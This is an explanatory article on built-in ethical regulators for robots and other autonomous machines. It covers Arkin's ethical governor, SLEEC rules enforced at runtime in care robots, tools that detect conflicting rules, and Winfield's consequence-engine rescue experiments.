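# Built-in self-regulation for the ethical behaviour of autonomous cyber-physical systems

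## What is a built-in regulator, and why would a machine need one?

A built-in regulator is a mechanism inside a machine that limits or corrects the machine's behaviour. Engineers and philosophers have proposed such mechanisms for robots, driverless vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world without step-by-step human direction. A machine with a regulator would stop or do something else if it were about to break an ethical or legal limit. This work is part of machine ethics, a small field that dates from the early 2000s.

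Suppose a care robot works in the flat of a frail woman who lives alone. It has a camera and a microphone, brings her tablets at eight, and can telephone a nurse. The robot is a cyber-physical system, a combination of computers, sensors and moving parts in which software acts on the physical world. *How will robots change our lives?* (Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) applies the term to networked computers, robots and artificial intelligence that interact with their surroundings, so driverless cars and crop-spraying drones also count.

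The robot also has autonomy, though in a narrow sense. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) defines autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control, and adds that this is "of a purely technological nature". In practice, people seldom leave such machines entirely alone. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, prefer the phrase "supervised autonomy": a person monitors the machine and can step in, but the machine makes the low-level decisions. A built-in regulator has to deal with these decisions, such as how close to stand to the woman or whether to repeat a reminder she has ignored.

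A machine's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A programmer may write the whole policy, with instructions such as "if it is eight o'clock and the tray is full, bring the tray." Or the robot may be a learning system, whose behaviour comes partly from data or experience. Over some weeks, it might learn when this particular woman responds to reminders. No programmer wrote that part of the policy, and people may have to test it to find out what the robot will do in an unfamiliar situation.

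### Where a regulator can sit

Machines of this kind run a loop, usually many times a second. Software turns sensor readings into an estimate of the situation (the woman is in her armchair, the tray is full). The policy selects an action, and the motors carry it out. The action changes the world slightly, and the next readings reflect the change. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, describes robot control as a mapping between stimuli and possible responses, in other words, a policy. Designers can put a regulator into this loop at four points.

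One option is to build the limit into the robot's goals. If the robot scores each plan by how many tablets the woman takes on time, the designers can subtract a large penalty from any plan that involves holding her arm. Such plans then score badly from the start, so nothing needs to block them. But a large enough gain elsewhere in the score can outweigh the penalty.

The regulator can also intervene before the machine chooses an action. The 2020 survey describes an "ethical layer" that works this way. The robot's controller generates possible actions, a simulation predicts how each would affect the robot and people nearby, and the layer rules out those in which a person comes to harm.

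A regulator can also act later, between the policy's choice and the motors, as a separate component that passes, blocks or replaces each command. The best-known design is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which tests each proposed action against stored constraints before the machine may carry it out. Engineers can build such a checker without changing the policy or even fully understanding it. However, the checker receives the command late, so it has little time to act, and it needs a safe fallback, such as braking, for when it blocks the machine's normal behaviour. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robots that handle objects, combining a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a check against explicit rules.

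The last point at which a regulator can intervene is after the machine has acted. The European Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records everything the machine does, including the logic behind its decisions. Such a record becomes part of a regulator only if the machine itself acts on it, for instance by undoing the action or tightening a limit for next time. Parliament's annexed code for engineers includes a version of this, a "reversibility model" that specifies which actions the robot can undo and how.

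Reviewing a stretch of behaviour can also catch problems that checks on single actions miss. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises ethical governors and similar designs for judging only individual actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far the machine has strayed from acceptable conduct. Forty reminders about tablets in one afternoon are harmful, for example, even though each might pass a check on its own.

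### Machines that regulate themselves and industries that do

"Self-regulation" has an older meaning in law and politics, that of an industry or profession writing rules for its own members. A briefing by EPRS (2016), the European Parliament's research service, mentions rules of this kind (guidelines, codes of conduct and standards from professional associations) as possible ways to govern cyber-physical systems. Another example is the code for robotics engineers annexed to the 2017 resolution, which is voluntary and treats humans, not robots, as the responsible agents.

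The information-systems consultant Roger Clarke defines regulation as "the exercise of control over the behaviours of entities". This definition covers both built-in regulation, where the entity is a machine, and outside regulation, where it is a company or an engineer. Outside regulation means the limits that people and institutions impose on a machine's makers and users. It includes codes of conduct that makers impose on themselves, because a manufacturer could sign every such code and still sell a robot with no regulator inside it.

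### Safety and ethics

Safety here means avoiding physical harm. A device that stops the care robot's arm before it strikes the woman is a safety device, and factories have used similar ones for decades. Ethics is broader. A robot that follows her into the bathroom with its camera running invades her privacy without injuring her; the European Parliament's model licence for users mentions switching off video monitors "during intimate procedures". A robot that scolds her in front of visitors offends her dignity. In a care home, one that always serves the loudest resident first is unfair to the others. A robot that stands still while she chokes harms her through inaction.

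The two overlap a good deal. Choking is a physical harm, so the last example belongs to both. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, identify ethical questions in ordinary safety engineering, including risk transfer and the trade-off between capability and risk. For example, a driverless car that brakes hard for a pedestrian lowers the risk to the pedestrian but raises it for the motorcyclist behind. An engineer can use crash data to estimate the two risks, but not to decide who ought to bear them. The care robot has the same difficulty in the bathroom, where turning the camera off protects the woman's privacy but may leave her on the floor longer after a fall.

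*Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems* (Trentesaux and Karnouskos, 2022) illustrates an ethical controller with the example of a fire on an autonomous train. Stopping is usually the safe fallback for a train, but during a fire it could strand the passengers in a tunnel.

This suggests that engineers should consider both kinds of risk together, and the *RAIN Principles for Safe Autonomous Systems White Paper* recommends that hazard assessments include risks with an ethical impact alongside safety and security. However, Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2020) write in *Ethical Behaviour Aspects of Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineering teams often see ethics as an add-on and rarely consider it properly during design.

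Some critics argue that the "ethical" robots demonstrated so far merely extend the range of safe behaviour, and that "safety plus" would be a better name. Winfield and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which you see a child, absorbed in her phone, about to walk into a hole in the pavement, and you stop her. They argue that you kept her safe but also acted morally, because you foresaw the consequence and acted out of care for her. They concede that robots have no intentions, but argue that an ethical robot embodies the good intentions of its designers.

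This reply does not quite work, because the designers of seat belts also had good intentions, and nobody calls a seat belt ethical. The first half of the thought experiment is more useful than the second. The bystander, unlike the seat belt, anticipates that someone else is about to be harmed and intervenes. A machine can do that in a limited way, whatever one thinks about its intentions. Winfield and colleagues make only a modest claim, borrowed from a moral philosopher they consulted, that such a robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration".

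### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

How much ethics a machine would need in order to regulate itself depends on what sort of agent it is supposed to be. The usual scheme comes from the philosopher James Moor, who set it out in 2006 and restated it for general readers in 2009. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes the following:

- Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
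- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, typically for safety or security. Moor's examples are cockpit alarms that warn of the ground or of another aircraft, and cash machines that check the account and cap daily withdrawals.
- Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
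- Full ethical agents make ethical judgements and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, the capacity to have thoughts about things). Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Proposals for built-in regulators concern implicit and explicit agents, and none requires a full agent. A force limit in the care robot's arm makes the robot an implicit agent. A component that uses stored principles to weigh the woman's privacy against her health would bring it closer to an explicit agent. Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents because he thought implicit agents were not enough and full agents were too much to hope for. Winfield and colleagues add that the step from implicit to explicit agents is large, and that the step from explicit to full agents is far larger, "a huge gulf".

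The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is less clear than the list suggests. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. For example, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz built a robot that declines an instruction if it infers that obeying would damage it. The robot reasons about obligation and permissibility, which seems to make it explicit, but Winfield and colleagues class it as implicit because it is designed only to avoid bad outcomes for itself. In 2019 they found only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots of any kind, all in constrained laboratory settings and all with very limited ethics.

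### From Asimov to the European Parliament

The idea of building limits into a machine is much older than any of these robots. Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround", published in March 1942, set out three laws that every robot in his fiction carries in its brain. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. The order determines which law takes precedence when two conflict. Asimov later added a law about harm to humanity as a whole and placed it ahead of the other three.

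Asimov wrote the laws to generate plots through their failures. Sandberg (2016), in *Law-abiding robots?*, points out that the typical puzzle in the stories is how a robot could follow the laws and still behave in an unwanted way. Moor traces some of the trouble to the first law. If a robot must prevent harm and not merely refrain from causing it, it might have to leave its owner and roam the world looking for people to protect. A robot assistant might obstruct its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk. The clause forbidding harm through inaction makes the law look ethical and not just safe, but also makes it unmanageable.

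Legislators took up the subject in the 2010s. The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs was preparing rules on robotics under Mady Delvaux, a member of the Parliament, and asked for evidence. The Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA, responded in 2016 with a foresight study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, looking ahead to 2050. Van Woensel and colleagues describe its three phases. Experts first surveyed technical trends in areas such as healthcare, transport and farming. They then wrote scenarios of what might go wrong, and finally worked backwards from the scenarios to the laws that might need changing. The study concluded, among other things, that safety regulations needed updating for machines that work close to people.

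In a companion article, *Will autonomous machines make us safer?*, Van Woensel and McCormack (2016) raised the questions behind built-in regulators: whether people are safe in close contact with machines that have no moral code to follow, and who would choose the code.

Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February 2017, asking the European Commission to propose a directive. The resolution did not itself make law. Its preamble had already attracted attention in draft for a remark about Asimov's laws. In the version that Sandberg quoted in July 2016, the laws must apply to designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware, "if ever", because they cannot be turned into machine code. Parliament dropped the words about self-awareness from the adopted text. That text still applies the laws to the designers, producers and operators of robots, "including robots assigned with built-in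 autonomy and ...", because "those laws cannot be converted into machine code".

The difficulty of programming Asimov's laws does not rule out built-in regulators. The laws are hard to program because "harm" and "inaction" have no definition a computer could apply in every situation. Sandberg agreed with the draft on this point, but thought it missed that people can put parts of their moral and legal codes into software. For example, a speed limit is fairly easy to code, and so is a rule that the camera stays off in the bathroom.

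Parts of the resolution itself lend some support to this view. Its preamble calls on developers to build in security and ethics from the outset. Under its model licence, designers should include kill switches and ensure that a robot operates in line with ethical and legal principles. It is hard to see how they could do all of this without some kind of regulator inside the machine.

### Three reasons for building limits in

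The most straightforward reason is speed. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, so if it hands control back to an inattentive driver, it travels a long way before the driver reacts. The European Parliament called driver reaction time in an unplanned takeover "of vital importance". For decisions this fast, a limit has to operate inside the machine to work at all. The argument is weaker where there is time to ask a person. The care robot can ring the nurse about a missed tablet, and for surgical robots Parliament insisted that the final decision on carrying out a treatment remain with a human surgeon.

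Another reason for a built-in regulator is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Open environments are varied, and a learning system's behaviour can change after testing. *A Vision of Applied Ethics in Industrial Cyber-Physical Sytems* makes this point about industrial machines, whose evolving knowledge makes them harder to validate during development. A regulator that works while the machine is running can respond to circumstances that no test covered.

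However, the people who write the regulator's rules are no better at foreseeing the future than the people who designed the policy. The regulator helps only if its task is easier than the policy's, as it is when a simple limit, such as a maximum force, holds across situations nobody listed. Many ethical limits are not that simple. Winfield and colleagues note that a robot must first perceive that a person is at risk, and that the risk depends on context, such as how frail the person is and whether a nurse is in the room.

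The remaining reason for a built-in regulator is that law changes slowly. In 2017 the European Parliament urged that EU law should not "stay behind the curve of technological development", and asked the Commission for legislation on questions foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years, which is a long time to predict in robotics. A manufacturer can alter a regulator with a software update, perhaps within days of an accident. This speed is an advantage when the change is an obvious repair, but the advantage is less clear when the change settles a contested question, such as how much privacy an old woman should give up for a faster response to a fall. The manufacturer then makes alone, in a few days, the kind of choice that takes legislatures longer partly because other people get a say.

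## How does a machine check its actions against written rules?

To check an action against a rule, a machine needs the rule in a form that software can evaluate, sensor readings translated into the same terms, and a response for when the check fails. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is the usual starting point because it has all three and its logic is simple.

### The ethical governor

Arkin designed the governor for military robots. In 2009 he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype for an armed drone and tested it in simulation. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The prototype examines any action that would use lethal force.

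The governor stores each constraint as a short record of its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin (the laws of war, or the rules of engagement for one mission) and whether it is currently active. The record also contains a plain English description for people and a logical formula for the software. For example, the formula for the ban on attacking cultural property is true if the drone has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The governor keeps the laws of war in a long-term store, which people can change only with two-key permission, and the mission's rules in a short-term store.

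When the drone's software proposes to fire, the governor works through the following steps:

1. It turns sensor data, mission maps and the proposed action into simple statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone".
2. It tests the prohibitions. If the formula of even one active prohibition is true, the governor blocks the action.
3. It tests the obligations, and at least one must be true. If nothing requires the drone to fire, the governor blocks the action even though nothing forbids it.
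4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If even the best one would do too much damage for a target of that military importance, the governor blocks the action.

The governor blocks an action by sending a message to the component that controls access to the weapons. In the prototype, the drone then resumes its mission. The governor also reports the failed constraint to the drone's planning software, so that the planner or a human commander can look for an alternative. The design also requires the governor to warn the operator of the possible violation and explain it using the English description in the constraint's record. The record's on/off field allows an operator to override the constraint.

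Arkin's group ran two main scenarios. In one, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though it might still have killed the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the table of acceptable damage permitted low collateral damage for a target that important.

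The figures in that table were hypothetical, and so were the weapon data. More importantly, the simulation supplied the facts. Arkin's group assumed that a drone would eventually be able to tell soldiers from civilians reliably, and called this a major assumption. So the scenarios tested whether the logic gives the intended answer when the inputs are correct, which is the easier half of the problem. (Arkin also proposed a mechanism modelled on guilt, which responds to the results of past actions, but the governor works only from constraints that people wrote beforehand.)

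### An ethical controller for trains and factories

The governor has a single procedure for every situation. The ethical controller that Trentesaux and Karnouskos propose for industrial systems first classifies the situation, meaning the combination of an event and the machine's current state. It then uses one of three strategies:

- If the situation is normal and raises no ethical risk, the controller applies an ordinary safety filter, such as a cap on speed.
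- If it recognises the situation and ethics is at risk, it applies written rules. If the rules leave several options open, or rule out all of them, it simulates the options and compares the results.
- If it does not recognise the situation, no written rule applies. It simulates a small set of default behaviours and picks the best.

Trentesaux and Karnouskos illustrate the middle strategy with a train fire in a tunnel. The controller recognises the fire because its designers foresaw such events. But Trentesaux and Karnouskos point out that a rule requiring an emergency stop in case of fire does not mean "stop right now". A human driver would still choose when to stop. They therefore give the controller three permissible versions of the rule: stop at once, stop at the end of the tunnel, or stop 300 metres beyond it.

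The controller tests three stopping points in a digital twin, a simulation of the train that uses current sensor data. In the simulation, stopping at once saves 63 of the 90 passengers, stopping at the end of the tunnel saves 84, and stopping 300 metres further on saves 83. The controller chooses the end of the tunnel. Before it acts, it records how it reached the decision, so that investigators can examine it and designers can write a better rule.

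Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn readers not to take the numbers literally, because their models of fire and human behaviour are very simple. For example, the simulation counts a passenger as dead once the surrounding temperature passes a threshold, although the paper mentions that people trapped in a tunnel may also choke. A difference of one passenger between the last two options therefore means little. The case still shows how little the written rules decided, since they only narrowed the choice to three stopping points, and the choice among those three depended on the simulation.

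### How people write SLEEC rules

Neither design covers how people such as nurses or lawyers could write the rules. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are an attempt to let them do so. Each rule consists of a default duty followed by exceptions in a fixed order. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example about a care robot. The robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If she is undressed, it refuses and explains why. If she is also distressed, it warns her and opens them.

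*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team arrives at such rules. The team should include ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and users. They list what the robot can sense and do, and choose the principles that matter for it, such as privacy or autonomy. A robot cannot detect autonomy, so the team looks for a proxy it can detect. In the paper's example, the proxy is the user's assent, which the robot checks by speech recognition. The team then writes a default rule for each sensitive capability and adds exceptions for cases where the rule would be wrong.

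Sometimes this process reveals that the robot lacks a sensor it needs, or that the problems caused by a capability, such as a camera, outweigh its benefits. If the team cannot find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project and consider that a good outcome.

### Nine rules for a rehabilitation robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of SLEEC rules in operation. The robot in the paper works in a rehabilitation centre with patients who have diabetes. It leads exercise sessions, brings meals, and reads each patient's heart rate and glucose trend from a smartwatch.

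They write each rule in the form "IF condition THEN duty", followed by any number of exceptions in the form "UNLESS condition IN WHICH CASE duty". A rule can have a scope, such as mealtime, outside which it does not apply. A duty can have a delay ("AFTER 1 minute") or a deadline, with another duty to fall back on if the robot misses it. There are nine rules in all:

| Rule | Scope | Default | Exceptions, in order |
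|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Start of training | Patient ready: greet her in her language and begin | She values privacy: also close the door. Room too warm: ask to keep the door open. A last exception concerns whether the robot has asked |
| S1a | Start of training | She agrees to an open door: greet her and begin | None |
| S1b | Start of training | She refuses and the room is too warm: close the door, alert the nurse | None |
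| S2 | Training | Not exercising: show the next exercise after one minute | Too few repetitions: encourage her. Already encouraged: ask for her input on the screen. Physical problems from the exercise: suspend the session, alert the nurse |
| S2a | Training | Complains of tiredness while exercising: encourage her | Prefers silence: do nothing |
| S3 | Any time | Someone requests her data: share it | No consent, or person unauthorised: refuse and explain |
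| S4 | Any time | Asks for food between meals: explain why not | Low glucose: give an approved snack, inform the nurse |
| S5 | Mealtime | Not ready: remind her to eat | Asleep: wake her gently within five minutes, or else alert the nurse. In REM sleep: let her sleep, inform the nurse. At risk of hypoglycaemia: alert the nurse |
| S6 | Mealtime | Ready: deliver the meal | Wants food outside her diet: explain and deliver the planned meal. Exercise results allow a change, or she is particularly distressed: deliver a different approved food |

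De Sanctis and colleagues drafted the rules themselves and revised them after interviewing four academics who had published on SLEEC rules. One interviewee's comments led to rule S2a, on tired patients. The interviewees disagreed about why the robot should not share data without consent. Two thought this protected the patient's autonomy. Another saw it as simply a legal requirement, and De Sanctis and colleagues agreed. The paper reports no interviews with patients or nurses.

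### The enforcement loop

The rules run in a separate piece of software alongside the robot's main program. This is a case of runtime enforcement, which means watching a system while it operates and changing its behaviour when it would break a stated rule. The software repeats a cycle with four stages:

1. **Monitor.** It collects sensor readings and converts them into the conditions that appear in the rules. A room temperature of 26 °C or more, for instance, becomes "the room is too warm".
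2. **Analyse.** When a condition changes, it evaluates a formal model of the rules to find out which of them now apply.
3. **Plan.** It produces a list of duties, with any delays and deadlines.
4. **Execute.** It translates the duties into tasks, such as displaying a question on the robot's screen, and passes them to the robot's own task manager. These tasks take priority over whatever the robot had planned.

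The people in charge can replace the model of the rules while the robot is running, without changing its main program. Casadei and colleagues achieve a similar separation by writing a different version of the robot's behaviour for each exception. Software switches between the versions as conditions change.

Arkin's governor checks proposed actions, whereas the SLEEC enforcer checks the situation and issues duties. The enforcer can therefore make the robot call a nurse when the main program had not planned to, which a filter on proposed actions cannot do. But it does not inspect the robot's plans, so it won't stop a harmful action unless a rule applies at that moment.

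### The exercise rule in practice

Rule S2 is the one that De Sanctis and colleagues use as their running example. Suppose a patient has to do ten knee bends.

She does all ten repetitions and rests. She is not exercising and has done enough, so the default applies. The robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.

The next day she stops after six. The exception for too few repetitions applies, so the robot encourages her. If she still does not move, the exception for patients who have already had encouragement applies too, so the robot asks on its screen how she would like to continue. She might choose a longer rest or a drink of water.

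On another day she stops after six, the robot encourages her, and she reports that her knee hurts. All the exceptions now hold, so the robot tells her the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

But suppose her knee already hurts when she stops at six. The robot encourages her first, because the software reads the exceptions from the top and stops at the first one that is false. In symbols, with C₀ as the default condition and C₁, C₂ and so on as the exceptions, the duty attached to exception *i* applies only when

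C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁

is true, that is, when the default condition and every exception up to *i* hold and the next one does not. (For the last exception, there is no next one to rule out.) Pain is the last exception in this rule, so it counts only after too few repetitions and after encouragement. It gets worse if the patient grits her teeth and finishes all ten knee bends. She has then done enough repetitions, the software never reaches the question of pain, and a minute later the robot shows her the next exercise.

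De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order deliberately. They argue that it keeps the robot's response proportionate and helps the robot tell a patient who lacks motivation from one with a physical problem. They acknowledge that severe physical problems need a faster response, and leave those to the robot's main program, outside the SLEEC rules.

This defence is only partly convincing. A patient with moderate pain is the most likely to hurt herself by carrying on, yet she is neither unmotivated nor an emergency. A separate rule for pain, with no conditions about repetitions, would cover her case.

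People may also read the rule differently from the software. Calinescu and colleagues define exceptions differently. On the most natural reading of their definition, the outermost true exception prevails whether or not the earlier ones hold, so under the same rule the robot would fetch the nurse at once. Casadei and colleagues describe the active exception in words as "the last clause in the ordered sequence whose condition holds", which would also have the robot fetch the nurse, but their formula requires the earlier exceptions to hold as well. A physiotherapist who approved the exercise rule on paper could easily think the robot would respond to pain immediately.

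### Test results

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer on 750 simulated cases. Each case had randomly chosen conditions and a list of the duties that should follow. A small wheeled robot stood in for the care robot, and a test program supplied the sensor information. The enforcer issued the expected duties in every case.

This is a good result for the software, but the expected duties came from the same rules, so a mistaken rule would also pass. The published version of rule S1 seems to contain such a mistake. Under its last exception, the robot does nothing if permission "was not asked", which, read literally, means that it never asks. The intended condition was presumably that the robot had already asked, since rules S1a and S1b apply after that point. This is probably an error in the write-up, but expert review and testing against the rules could both miss such errors.

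The enforcer took 76.1 milliseconds on average to deliver a duty, and 104 at most. Passing messages and preparing data took most of that time, while evaluating the rules took under 2 milliseconds. These delays make no difference in an exercise session, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel almost three metres during the longest one, so the set-up would suit a car less well.

In 5,500 further cases with artificial rules, evaluation time also grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses made it about four times as long. The largest real rule set considered, for a self-driving car, would still take only about 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

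De Sanctis and colleagues also ran the enforcer on ARI, a commercial humanoid robot, but tried only the exercise rule. ARI carried out the correct duty for the conditions. The prototype did not implement time limits, so neither the one-minute rest nor the five-minute deadline for waking a patient has been tested on this robot.

### Rules that conflict

When a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer each contribute rules, some of the rules are likely to clash. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot that must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another rule requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, but forbids a call during those four minutes if she does not agree to one. Suppose the robot finds her on the floor at noon, she refuses a call, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. The first rule then requires a call by 12:03, but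 the second forbids one before 12:04.

Software can find such clashes before anyone builds the robot. A toolkit called SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs and looks for two that the robot cannot always obey together. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool that translates the whole rule set into logic and searches for five kinds of fault:

- a rule that leads to a violation whenever anything triggers it
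- a rule that clashes with others only in some situations, as with the smoke alarm
- a redundant rule, which adds nothing to the rest
- a set so restrictive that the robot cannot do its job
- a set so loose that it permits something the team wanted to prevent

In a preliminary study, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and a doctor, wrote 233 rules with an early version of the tool. The tool found 40 faults, about one for every six rules. If it finds no faults, it produces a proof that the rules contain none of the kind it looked for, according to *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024).

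LEGOS-SLEEC also found a fault in the home-care rules. The rule forbids the robot to call for help without the woman's agreement, which she cannot give if she is unconscious on the floor and most needs help. Calinescu and colleagues change the rule so that the ban applies only if she is responsive. The robot must then be able to check whether she is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

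For the smoke alarm, Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling from four minutes to one. This removes the contradiction but leaves the user worse off, because the robot can now call after a minute even if she has refused help and there is no smoke. An exception for smoke alarms would be more precise, and elsewhere in the paper they do treat the alarm as having priority.

The tools can locate a conflict, but people have to settle it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a patient changes her consent while a system is tracking her vital signs outdoors. Her new settings rule out the tracking, but stopping it would defeat the medical purpose. LEGOS-SLEEC identified the two rules responsible, but logic can't determine whether her consent or her monitoring should come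 first.

### Vague words

A robot can't apply a rule about a "distressed" patient until someone defines distress in terms of sensor readings. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) defines similarly vague terms in the requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. "In a timely manner" becomes "within 30 seconds", and a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions becomes a probability of at least 0.9. Setting that probability means deciding that missing one potential collision in ten is acceptable.

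Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, tackle distress with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. They apply it to the curtain rule. The robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and works out how well each reading fits labels such as "medium" or "high". A table of rules then assigns a level of distress to each combination of labels, with 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. Each rule receives a weight equal to its worst-fitting reading, and the final score is the weighted average:

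D\* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the level of distress that rule *i* assigns and wᵢ is its weight. If the result is above 0.6, the robot treats the user as highly distressed and opens the curtains even if she is undressed.

They handle clothing in a similar way. The user gives each kind of garment a value and sets a threshold, such as 0.8. A top (0.4) and trousers (0.5) add up to 0.9, so someone wearing both counts as dressed, while one sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) add up to only 0.23.

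The method makes the definition explicit, so people can argue about it, and the user can set part of it herself. But the score is somewhat less precise than it looks. In Assadi and Inverardi's example it is 0.635, which they class as high distress. If only "medium" and "high" rules contributed to the average, medium would have 55 per cent of the weight and high 45 per cent. In that case, the robot would expose an undressed woman to the street based on readings that lean towards medium distress. A fast pulse and a raised temperature can also come from a fever. Assadi and Inverardi have not tested the method on people, so nobody knows how often the score would match a nurse's judgement.

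Another approach is to have a trained model translate the rules. *LabGuard* (2026) converts safety rules that chemists wrote for one another into checks that pass, modify or block a laboratory robot's proposed actions. This saves labour, but the translation can change a rule's meaning without anyone noticing.

### Situations that no rule covers

De Sanctis and colleagues define the robot's behaviour as ethically acceptable when no rule calls for a correction, but acknowledge that this holds only if the rules are complete. If the rules miss something important, the robot may do harm without the enforcer detecting a problem. To guard against this, they rely on careful drafting and expert interviews. LEGOS-SLEEC can check whether a rule set allows a particular harm, but only after someone has thought of that harm and written it down. Calinescu and colleagues list when a rule set is sufficient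 as an open problem, and quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

If people can't write a complete set of rules, they can at least add rules as gaps appear. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) treats law for robots as a process with no end point, and tests whether a robot can adapt to rules added while it is running. Adding a rule after an accident helps prevent later accidents of the same kind, but it comes too late for the first one.

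Trentesaux and Karnouskos illustrate their strategy for unrecognised situations with an automated factory whose designers planned for a single fire, but where two break out at once. The controller simulates four default responses for the 37 workers. Sounding the alarm and opening every door, the usual procedure, saves 28. Directing everyone to the west exit saves 32, while directing them to the east exit saves only 12. The controller chooses the west exit. It can still act when the rules don't cover the situation, but its choice is only as good as its simulation, and the designers still had to supply the list of responses.

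Where there is no such strategy, the outcome depends on the regulator's default. Arkin's governor blocks lethal force unless an obligation requires it, so if the rule writers forget an obligation, the drone doesn't fire (a forgotten prohibition is more dangerous). The SLEEC enforcer does nothing when no rule applies, so the robot carries on with its main program. Blocking is a sensible default for a weapon, since failing to fire is usually the less harmful mistake. A default for a care robot is much harder to find, because a patient can come to harm whether the robot carries on or stops.

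## How does a machine judge an action by its results?

A machine whose written rules do not cover a situation can still judge an action by its results. It can predict the results with a simulation before it acts, or measure them afterwards and adjust its later behaviour. The automated train in the tunnel used prediction to choose among stopping points that its rules already permitted. Some experimental robots have based all their ethical decisions on prediction.

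### The consequence engine

A consequence engine is a simulation inside a robot that predicts what each possible action would lead to. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, built one for e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The engine contains a model of the robot and of anyone else nearby, and it runs in a loop:

1. The robot's controller lists the actions it could take next.
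2. The engine simulates each action, together with what the others nearby will probably do in the meantime.
3. It scores the predicted outcome for the robot and for the others.
4. It blocks the actions that score badly, or forces the robot to take a particular one.

Winfield's article for the robotics site Robohub, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), explains the logic with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight on or turn right. Going straight on takes it into the hole, and turning right probably makes it collide with the person. If only the robot's safety mattered, it would stand still or turn left, but colliding with the person might be the only way to keep them out of the hole.

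If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. If her safety depends on what the robot does, it takes the action that is safest for her, even at some risk to itself. Winfield notes that this closely matches Asimov's first law, including the clause about inaction. The robot needs no specific rule about blocking people who walk towards holes, because the rescue follows from the simulation.

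Winfield's group tried this on a robot-football pitch, with a marked square as the hole. They gave the ethical robot the hole's location and a destination beyond it. A second robot, standing in for the person, could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. In every run, the ethical robot left its route and drove into the second robot's path. This triggered the second robot's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. The ethical robot then went on to its destination.

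### Two people in danger

Winfield's group found the robot's perfect record a little dull, so they added a second stand-in for a person, also heading for the hole. They deliberately wrote no rule for choosing between the two, because they thought such a rule should come from ethicists and they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

In 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two stand-ins 16 times and both of them three times. It saved neither in the other 14 runs, or 42 per cent, although there was clearly time to save one. Videos showed that in these runs the robot set off towards one stand-in, detected the other almost immediately, and turned round. Winfield called this dithering, and it left the robot too little time to reach either.

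This can happen because the rule ignores what the robot is already doing. The engine compares the options again in each cycle, so a small movement by either stand-in can change which rescue looks better. A person might also hesitate, but would usually see that a rescue already under way is worth more than one not yet begun.

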